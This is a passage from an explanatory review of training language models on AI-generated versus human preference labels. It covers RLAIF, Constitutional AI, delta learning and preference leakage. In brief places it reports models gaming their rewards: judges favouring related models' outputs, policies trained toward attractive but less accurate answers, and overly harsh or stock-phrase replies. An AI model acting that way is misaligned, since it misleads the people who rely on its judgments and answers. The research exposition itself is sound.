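They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens somewhat likelier than at the ordinary temperature of 1. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, sampling at 0.8 changes them to about 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. The five responses therefore still differ, but they contain fewer odd word choices. A temperature of 0 would have produced the same response five times, so PairRM would have had nothing to rank.

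PairRM comes from the *LLM-Blender* (2023) project, which uses a ranker that reads two responses together instead of scoring each one alone. Five responses make ten possible pairs, so a ranker of this kind has to combine several comparisons to give each response a score. PairRM is a small network trained for this one task, so it costs much less to run than GPT-4.

PairRM was trained partly on human judgments. Its repository page, Hugging Face's *PairRM* (2023), lists six training datasets. In three of them, people compared summaries, answers based on web research, or replies from an assistant. The fourth contains votes from Chatbot Arena, the fifth has "synthetic" in its name, and the sixth is UltraFeedback.

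PairRM therefore combines human preferences with GPT-4's and applies them to responses that neither the human labelers nor GPT-4 had seen. Its training data probably also included many of the prompts in SimPO's Instruct data, since both used UltraFeedback. SimPO's Instruct labels are model labels in that no person judged the pairs, but they depend on the large number of human labels used to train PairRM.

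UltraFeedback also used human labels to train its reward model, UltraRM. Of the 749,702 training pairs, 340,025 came from GPT-4's grades and the other 55% from three datasets of human choices. A version trained only on GPT-4's grades predicted human preferences less accurately, averaging 66.8% compared with 71.0% for the version trained on both. However, it was less accurate only on the three test sets that came from the same sources as the human training data. On the web-research questions, which neither version had trained on, the two were practically equal, at 65.1% and 65.2%. The human labels seem to have improved UltraRM's accuracy on particular kinds of comparison more than its accuracy in general.

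### Written principles: Constitutional AI

GPT-4's grading guide described a good response in general. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles more narrowly, to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful, using no harmlessness data, and that often complied with harmful requests.

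In the first stage, the researchers gave this model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model another 140,335. The researchers then asked the model to criticise each answer according to a principle and rewrite it. In one example, the first answer recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The critique was that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advised against it.

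The model went through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Further revisions raised harmlessness scores slightly but lowered helpfulness scores. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and larger models produced revisions that were almost as harmless without them.

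The second stage produced the preference labels. The fine-tuned model generated two responses to each of the 182,831 prompts, and a separate pretrained model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better, based on one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, described as what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The pretrained model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" became a soft label, which worked much better than a hard one.

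Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still supplied about 43% of the comparisons, because Constitutional AI replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

In a variant of the second stage, the helpful RLHF model reasoned step by step before answering. This reasoning usually ended in a clear choice, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflected real uncertainty. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. To match a 60% label, the reward model must score the two responses only 0.41 apart, compared with 1.39 for an 80% label. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

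Crowdworkers then talked to the trained models and compared their responses. They rated the assistants trained with AI feedback as more harmless than one trained on human labels of both helpfulness and harmlessness. These assistants were also almost never evasive, and usually explained why they objected to a request instead of just declining.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of who did the labelling, however. The crowdworkers were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project that had asked only for the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasiveness. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap.

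Too much training made the policy overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. Written principles let a developer change the criteria and generate new labels without going back to annotators.

In the basic version of the second stage, the judge was a pretrained model with no preference training, so unlike GPT-4, it had not learned from human preference labels. People influenced its answers through the principles and a few worked examples in its prompt. The sixteen one-sentence principles are much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of individual labels. However, a small group of researchers wrote them and chose them in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. The researchers recommend that a larger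 group of stakeholders revise them.

### Pairs without a judge: delta learning

A developer can label pairs of responses without reading them by assuming that the generally better model wrote the better response. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this assumption in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even if it could write a better response than either.

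Their simplest experiment counted the bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, since the model imitated the examples. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three headings left the original average nearly unchanged. DPO had taught the model the direction of the difference within each pair, and the model went far beyond the examples. This would be welcome for a quality such as accuracy, but it could happen with any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones.

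GPT-4o judged the responses in Tülu 3's preference data, and the chosen ones came mostly from large models. In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced this data but kept the 271,000 prompts and the starting model, which had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. A small model wrote all the new chosen responses, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote the rejected ones.

| Preference data | Who decided the label | Benchmark average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Benchmark average after DPO |
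|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | Model size | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Model size | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Model size | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses | GPT-4o | | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | GPT-4o | Several models, some with over 70B parameters | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original over 11 benchmarks, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the original's. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs, and replacing those labels with GPT-4o's made little difference to the average benchmark score. The recipe also worked with a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B, and with SimPO in place of DPO.

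The best result is slightly less surprising than the averages suggest, because Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the starting model overall but scored about twice as high on the MATH benchmark (63.1% compared with 31.2%). Some of the improvement in mathematics could therefore come from better examples. That explanation is less likely for the Llama pairs. Llama 3.2 3B solved 75.7% of GSM8K's problems and the starting model 76.0%, yet training on the pairs raised the starting model's score to 81.5%.

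Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. A student and two weaker teachers are each represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. If the teachers' directions have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the correct one, the teachers are 60% and 53% accurate. A student with a cosine of 0.8 is 80% accurate, but the difference between the teachers' directions still has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction.

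That difference also includes the teachers' errors, but in a high-dimensional space those errors are nearly at right angles to the student's own. If all the errors are exactly at right angles to one another, a small step raises the student's cosine from 0.800 to 0.802. A step four times as large lowers it to 0.786, because the teachers' errors build up. Weak teachers can therefore improve a stronger student, but only for a limited amount of training.

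To find out what makes a preference pair useful, the researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average difference between GPT-4o's ratings of the two responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but further improvement added little.

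This partly conflicts with the experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, where the quality of the chosen response mattered most and a larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses added little. One study varied quality by selecting from five responses to each prompt, while the other changed the model that wrote the responses, which probably produces more consistent differences. The benchmarks also differed, with one study relying mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and the other averaging over 11 tests.

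Training sometimes made the model worse even though the chosen responses were better than the rejected ones. This happened when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when even the rejected response is much better than anything the policy would write, lowering its probability teaches the policy to avoid good behaviour.

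Delta learning removes the judge but still depends on earlier human work. Developers had already trained the small models to follow instructions, and the starting model had learned from responses that people or GPT-4o had written. People also designed the benchmarks used as evidence that the larger model in each pair is better. The assumption that the larger model is better is safest for skills that improve steadily with size. It offers no guidance on questions of value, such as when an assistant should refuse a request, because a larger model is not necessarily closer to what people want.

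### What current recipes use, and what labels cost

Open recipes have kept UltraFeedback's structure but use newer models. For Tülu 3, Ai2 collected responses from models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B and used GPT-4o to score them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. Ai2 built the preference data for OLMo 2 in almost the same way.

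Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt. A person who spent one minute on each of the 271,000 prompts would need about 4,500 hours, and the same budget would pay them about $2.20 an hour. One minute is optimistic, because the responses in UltraFeedback average 305 tokens and most people would need nearly four minutes just to read four of them. Delta learning eliminates the cost of the judge. When a 3-billion-parameter model writes the chosen responses, generating the data also takes only about 6% of the original computation.

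Human labels are affordable at the scale of early RLHF, which Bai and colleagues say typically used tens of thousands of them. They become too expensive when a developer wants hundreds of thousands of pairs, or new labels each time the policy or the criteria change. Most academic groups and open-source projects are in that position.

By 2026, preference pairs had become only one part of post-training. Lambert divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He says preference fine-tuning is mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Verifiable rewards suit tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and nobody has to compare two responses.

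Rubrics extend this approach to tasks that a program cannot check. Lambert classifies them as prompt-specific AI feedback. UltraFeedback's judge applied the same four criteria to every response, whereas a rubric for a medical question might require the answer to mention a particular drug interaction and recommend seeing a doctor. A judge model marks the response against each item, and the total serves as a reward. Because each response gets its own score, the developer can use reinforcement learning without forming pairs. The developer can also use the scores to rank several responses and form pairs for DPO. In both cases, the scores depend less on the judge's discretion and more on whoever writes the rubric, which may be a person or another model.

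## Tests of model labels against human labels

There are two ways to test whether a model's labels can replace human ones. The easier way is to count how often the model and people choose the same response. The more informative way is to train one policy on each set of labels and compare the results, but the policies then need a judge. A model judge may favour the policy trained on labels like its own, so the most convincing tests use human judges.

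### How often models and people agree

In the original DPO experiments, volunteers and GPT-4 compared summaries from three models, including DPO, with PPO summaries sampled at temperature 0. GPT-4 used a basic prompt to judge which summary covered the important points better, and a "concise" prompt that added conciseness as a criterion.

| Model compared with PPO | Win rate, volunteers | Win rate, GPT-4 with basic prompt | Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | GPT-4's agreement with volunteers | Volunteers' agreement with one another |
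|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% | 67–70% | 65% |
| SFT | 43% | 27% | 32% | 77–79% | Not measured |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 85–86% | 87% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers on 70% of the DPO comparisons, but it would have ranked DPO below PPO, the reverse of the volunteers' ranking. The researchers found that with this prompt GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. GPT-4 also gave lower win rates than the volunteers in every row of the table, which suggests a consistent difference in preferences.

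A model's rate of agreement with human labellers doesn't show whether its errors are random or systematic. Suppose that one summary in each pair is better, and that each human volunteer picks it 80% of the time and errs at random. Two volunteers then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A model judge that is wrong whenever the worse summary is much longer, and right on the other 80% of pairs, would also agree with any one volunteer 68% of the time. A majority vote of three volunteers would be right about 90% of the time, but asking the judge three times would still give 80%, because it would repeat the same errors.

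Agreement also depends on how the developer asks for a label. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators' ratings of two responses disagreed with the ranking between them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. Ties may account for some of this, because annotators can give two responses the same rating but have to rank one above the other. Even so, two sets of human labels can differ considerably when they are collected in different ways.

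Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured how a model's agreement with human labels changes with its size. They used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 to compare pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled. They also showed each pair in both orders to see how often the model chose the same position.

| Labeller | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen after swapping |
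|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% |

The largest model agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time, slightly above the 73% to 77% agreement between people that an earlier study estimated for this dataset. But Lee and colleagues tested only pairs that the human annotator had been confident about, which are probably easier to label. On dialogue, the best prompts reached 69.1% agreement with human labels for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

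The prompt affected agreement with human labels less than model size did. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and also adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. Worked examples in the prompt helped only with harmlessness. With eight examples, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%.

### Where the errors fall

An average can hide large differences between kinds of prompt. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to label responses to Chinese and English prompts. ChatGPT saw each pair in both orders and explained its comparison before scoring. People then checked 500 pairs in each main category.

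| Prompt type | Accuracy, ChatGPT alone | Accuracy, hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

ChatGPT's labels for multiple-choice questions matched human labels about 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Li, Xiao and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to score detailed, attractively written responses highly whether or not they were correct. It sometimes could not solve the problem itself, and it struggled to solve a problem, check two responses and score them in one go.

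The hybrid method judges responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions in two steps. The judge first compares each response's final answer with a reference answer, and correct responses automatically rank above incorrect ones. It then compares the reasoning of the correct responses. Two incorrect responses count as a tie, and the reward model does not use the pair. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the reference answers, which existing datasets supply or people write in advance.

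The labeller was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a 2026 model would solve far more of these problems unaided. But the pattern is likely to recur on problems too hard for the model doing the judging, since it then has to rely mostly on how the answers are presented.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (September 2026) collected three judgments from language models on which of two grammatical corrections was better, and kept a pair for training only if all three agreed. Four people then labelled 50 of the unanimous pairs and 50 of the split ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the model label matched it in 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. These are about 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

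Even when the models were unanimous, their preferences sometimes differed from people's. When one candidate was a freer rewrite of the sentence and the people reached a consensus, they preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of cases, and the models did in 66.7%. These percentages imply only a dozen such pairs.

### The RLAIF study

Lee and colleagues also ran one of the most direct comparisons between training on human labels and training on model labels. They had PaLM 2 L relabel the pairs in existing datasets of human preferences, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model labels. They used each reward model for reinforcement learning. When the reward model is trained on model labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

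The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The summarisation dataset had about 92,000 comparisons, and the two dialogue datasets had over 40,000 each. The policies and reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 XS. PaLM 2 L had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, so unlike GPT-4 it had not been through RLHF.

Three people ranked each set of the policies' responses without knowing a correct answer in advance. Both kinds of training tended to produce longer summaries, about 160 characters compared with 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated what the win rates would have been with responses of equal length.

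| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The unadjusted differences between model and human labels were not statistically significant. Much of the apparent gain on summaries came from length, equally for both kinds of label.

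On the harmlessness task, raters marked each response separately as harmless or harmful. They judged 88% of responses harmless after training on model labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training. The difference between model and human labels was significant, and adjusting for length slightly widened it. As with Constitutional AI, the human labels came from one group of crowdworkers following one set of instructions, so other human labels might have done better.

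The comparison was nearly a controlled trial. However, the model labels were soft, and on summaries the two reward models started from different checkpoints because each performed better from its own. Lee and colleagues also used a language model to help choose the final version of every policy. They tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after they adjusted for length. The finding that the labels are interchangeable therefore comes from tasks on which preference training works.

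When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, and that the policy trained on model labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind rating of 70 examples, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Agreement as a guide to training

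A labeller that agrees more with people might be expected to train a better policy. Lee and colleagues' summarisation results support this only loosely.

| Labels | Agreement with human labels | Reward model's accuracy on human labels | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | | 79.3% | 73% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed instructions and reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% to 71% |
| PaLM 2 L, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
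| PaLM 2 XS, detailed instructions and reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |

When PaLM 2 L was the labeller, the prompt whose labels matched human labels slightly more often also produced the better policy, which people preferred to the other prompt's policy in 59% of direct comparisons, although its reward model was less accurate. Labels from PaLM 2 XS matched human labels much less often, but the policy trained on them beat the starting model almost as often as the best policy did. After adjusting for length, the policies trained on labels from the largest and smallest labellers both had a win rate of 59%.

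PaLM 2 XS was the same size as the policy, so the labels did not have to come from a larger model. They may have worked because averaging over both orders of the responses removed much of the small model's strong position bias, leaving weak but useful information in the soft labels. The best prompt's win rate was 71% in one rating session and 67% in another, so small differences in the last column mean little.

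Lee and colleagues then dispensed with preference labels altogether. In direct RLAIF, the language model rates each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 6, 7 and 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Rescaling from the 1-to-10 range to −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.36.

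With PaLM 2 XS as the rater, the policy trained with direct scoring beat the starting model in 74% of comparisons on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. On summaries, people preferred it to the policy trained on the same rater's preference labels in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that information is lost when a reward model learns from labels, and that the reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct scoring avoids both problems, but the language model has to score every response during training.

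### Closer tests under DPO

A result from reinforcement learning may not carry over to DPO. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared sources of labels under DPO and IPO, using small Gemma and Llama models and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. One version of each model was trained on 50,000 original human labels, another on random labels, and a third on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations.

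Four people who had not written the study evaluated 250 pairs of responses. With DPO, training on the probe's labels gave worse results than training on the original labels, but clearly better results than training on random labels. With IPO, the probe's labels gave better results than either. The researchers concluded that DPO was the most sensitive to label noise of the methods they tested, which fits the argument by Azar and colleagues that DPO overfits to labels that look certain.

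A model judge's results went in the same direction as the people's in all six comparisons. However, a probe is a much simpler labeller than a large language model prompted to reason about two answers. The experiment shows that the label source can matter more under one loss than another, but a strong judge might have matched the human labels under DPO too.

### Preferred answers and satisfactory ones

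Human raters can prefer a policy's style while its answers become less reliable. Li, Xiao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO on ChatGPT's labels and had people evaluate it on 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories. The raters compared each response with the starting model's and marked whether the trained model's response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful.

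| Training | Satisfactory responses | Preference over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.9% | |
| ChatGPT labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| ChatGPT labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid labels, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Midway through training, raters preferred the new policy, yet it gave satisfactory answers to 11 fewer prompts than before. The preferred answers had often been correct already and had gained detail. For example, the starting model correctly gave the total cost of a haircut with a tip, and raters preferred the trained models' answers because they also showed the calculation. When asked about a classical Chinese poem, the policy trained on ChatGPT's labels added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

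The hybrid labels raised the number of satisfactory answers by five. With only 240 prompts, either change could be partly due to chance. The difference was clearer on benchmarks. After 360 training steps, the average score over four tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics fell from 47.3 to 39.4 with ChatGPT's labels but stayed at 47.3 with the hybrid labels. The hybrid training data also included about 1,000 extra pairs on harmful prompts, so the labels were not the only difference.

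This study did not train a policy on human labels, and people might also have rewarded style. It does show that a win rate alone, even from human raters, is not enough to establish that model labels can adequately replace human labels. Lee and colleagues' raters could check a summary against the post, but judging a reply about mathematics or literature may require knowledge that neither the rater nor the labeller has.

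### Better labels or a better teacher

Many experiments with model labels measure how much a model improves over its fine-tuned starting point. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, question whether the labels cause that improvement. In a typical open recipe of the time, GPT-3.5 wrote the responses for supervised fine-tuning and the stronger GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. The second stage therefore introduced a stronger model as well as a different kind of training.

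Sharma and colleagues used the same ShareGPT prompts throughout. They fine-tuned each base model on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on the rest, using GPT-4's preference labels. Each preference pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, which worked better than two from the fine-tuned model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts, without DPO.

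DPO usually raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses matched or beat DPO for every base model. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning responses and the labels, DPO added little or nothing.

One explanation is that preference training can only favor responses that are in the data. Sharma and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible responses, in which the teacher's typical response ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student learned from 500,000 pairs of its own responses, labeled using the true reward. It improved but did worse than a model that imitated the teacher, because its pairs contained too few good responses.

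The base model also affected the win rate. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs that included its own responses and 68.5% after training on pairs from Llama 7B. Llama 7B won 45.0% after training on its own pairs and still only 47.6% after training on Mistral's.

This critique applies more to claims about how much model labels add than to Lee and colleagues' comparison, where both policies started from the same model. It may still explain why both improved so much on summaries. The starting model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, which were so weak that training on almost any sensible labels could have improved it. Raters preferred the policy trained on model labels to those summaries 79% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 80% of the time.

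Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human labels. People find it easier to compare responses than to write them, so their comparisons may add information that their demonstrations lack. A strong language model can write the answer itself, which may cost less than reading and comparing two long responses. Delta learning improved a model without a stronger labeller, but that model had already learned from strong responses.

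### Combining human and model labels

Human and model labels can also complement each other, although simply pooling them may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model on both sets of labels. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons, against 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, and raters showed no significant preference between the two policies. People and the labelling model had labelled the same dataset, so the model's labels mostly added second opinions rather than new examples. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with cheap model labels and refining the result with human ones, or collecting many more model labels than human labels.

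At 2023 prices, labelling a pair of summaries cost an estimated $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a commercial annotation service. A budget of $6,700 would buy 10,000 human labels or more than 110,000 model labels, excluding the cost of training annotators.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels to guide the model ones. For each new pair, the system retrieves similar human-labelled pairs and includes them as examples in the prompts for several strong language models. These models judge the new pair repeatedly, in random order, and the system combines their answers. New human labels join the "gold" set, which supplies later examples, and model labels go into a separate "silver" set. After each round, the developers check their progress on held-out human-labelled pairs.

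Lee and colleagues found that fixed examples and repeated sampling both reduced agreement on summaries. That earlier result may not apply to Skywork, whose examples are similar to the pair being labelled and whose answers come from several models. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes a simpler method, in which a small model learns from a labelled set and then labels a much larger unlabelled one.

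A developer could also send some pairs to people and leave the rest to a model. The HRLAIF results suggest dividing the pairs by subject, with people providing reference answers for problems the judge cannot solve. The grammar study suggests sending people the pairs on which model judges disagree. In that study, however, people also agreed with one another less on these pairs. A single human label would therefore be weak evidence, and each pair may need several annotators.

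### When a model supplies the labels and the score

Training on a judge's labels and then evaluating with the same judge is circular. Suppose people like answers in paragraphs and answers in bullet points equally, but GPT-4 more often picks bullet points. A policy trained on GPT-4's labels will use more bullet points and score higher on any benchmark judged by GPT-4 than a policy trained on human labels, even though people find the two equally good.

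Using a different judge is not always enough, because the judge can still be related to the model that produced the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which the judge was the same model, a descendant of it, or another model in the same family. Preference leakage is the inflation of the trained model's score caused by that relationship.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set and had the three models judge the results. To measure leakage for two data sources, i and j, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The score is

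$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}, \quad A_j = \frac{W(j,j) + W(j,i)}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which corresponds to win rates of about 62% and 38%. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so two of the three pairs showed clear leakage.

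Li, Sun and colleagues varied the relationship and the training method, using Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini as the data sources.

| Relationship or method | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model writes responses and judges, SFT | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the judge's outputs, SFT | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation, SFT | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation, SFT | 2.8% |
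| Same model labels preferences and judges, DPO | 5.2% |
| Same model supplies examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

The DPO row is the most relevant to model labels. The student had first learned from human-written responses, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between two responses for each prompt. The student never imitated the judge's writing, so any bias had to enter through those choices. The 5.2% score is small, and the negative score in the last row suggests differences of a few points may be noise. Long or repeated training on a judge's labels could have a larger effect.

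Sharma and colleagues used the same model to supply the training data and evaluate the policies. They expected this to favour DPO, because DPO trains on the evaluator's preferences, but the difference between SFT and DPO in Li, Sun and colleagues' scores suggests that it could have favoured SFT on the evaluator's own responses instead. Some of SFT's success may therefore reflect GPT-4's bias towards text that resembles its own. Measuring how much would require a human evaluation.

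The judges did not seem able to identify their own students; when asked, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so their writing did carry traces of its source. In a later test, rewriting responses to remove stylistic features reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

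Telling the judge not to favour related models did not help. On pairs with human labels, Li, Sun and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model with how often it wrongly favoured the other model. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a warning. Calibrating the judge's scores on a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3. When a developer has no human labels to check against, using a judge from an unrelated model family is a simple precaution, though it may still share common biases, such as a bias toward longer responses.

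### Human votes on a SimPO model

SimPO's main results come from training on a reward model's labels and evaluating with GPT-4 Turbo, so a milder version of the same objection applies. The Chatbot Arena result for Gemma 2 9B is better evidence because people cast the votes, which means its improved ranking was not just an artefact of using one model to evaluate training on another's labels.

The votes do not show how human labels would have compared, because the leaderboard had no version of the model trained on human labels for the same responses. A direct test would train two models on the same prompts and responses with the same loss, one using human labels and the other using model labels, and have people vote on their outputs.

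Arena voters may also reward presentation, as HRLAIF's raters did. But the Gemma model they favored was no less accurate on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, after SimPO training than before.

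## How labelling errors reach the trained model

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction. If the labels consistently favour a trait, such as length or agreement with the user, that preference becomes part of the reward, and training can make the trait far more common in the policy's responses than the labels would suggest.

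### Random flips

Suppose that people prefer the better of two responses with probability p, and that the labeller reverses each label at random with probability e. The better response then wins the label with probability

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

If the better response would win 90% of the labels without errors (p = 0.9) and 20% of labels are flipped (e = 0.2), it wins 74% of them. The reward gap that best fits the labels is the log-odds of that rate, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The gap stays positive at any flip rate below one half, so the policy still learns to prefer the better response. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they favour the worse response.

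In this example, noise means that a developer would need about six times as many labels to establish the majority preference with the same statistical confidence. Noise also limits the gap that the policy can learn. With a flip rate of 0.2, no response can win more than 80% of the labels, so the learned gap cannot exceed 1.39, however strong the real preference.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe another common model of unreliable annotators, which multiplies every reward gap by a reliability factor. Halving all the gaps has the same effect on DPO's ideal policy as doubling β, so an unreliable annotator of this kind only keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But one factor per annotator may be too simple, because the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others.

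### A bonus for one trait

Now suppose that the labeller judges quality accurately but adds a bonus b to the score of any response with bullet points. The reward that best explains the labels includes the bonus. At DPO's ideal optimum, each response's probability is proportional to e^(r/β) times its reference probability, so the odds that the policy uses bullet points become

$$\text{odds}_{\text{biased}} = e^{b/\beta} \times \text{odds}_{\text{unbiased}}$$

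With b at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. Given two equally good responses, the labeller picks the bulleted one only 62% of the time, but a policy that would otherwise use bullet points in 10% of its responses would use them in 94%.

A bonus can also reverse a preference. If the bulleted response is worse by 0.3, people choose it 43% of the time, but it wins 55% of the labelled comparisons.

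Real training usually falls short of the factor of 148. The formula describes a policy that can set the probability of every response independently and has fully minimised the loss. A real policy starts with implicit rewards of zero, trains for an epoch or two at a low learning rate, and uses the same parameters for every prompt. A factor of 148 requires the log-odds of bullet points to rise by 5. If training raises them by only 2, the odds increase by a factor of 7.4, and the share of bulleted responses would still rise from 10% to 45%.

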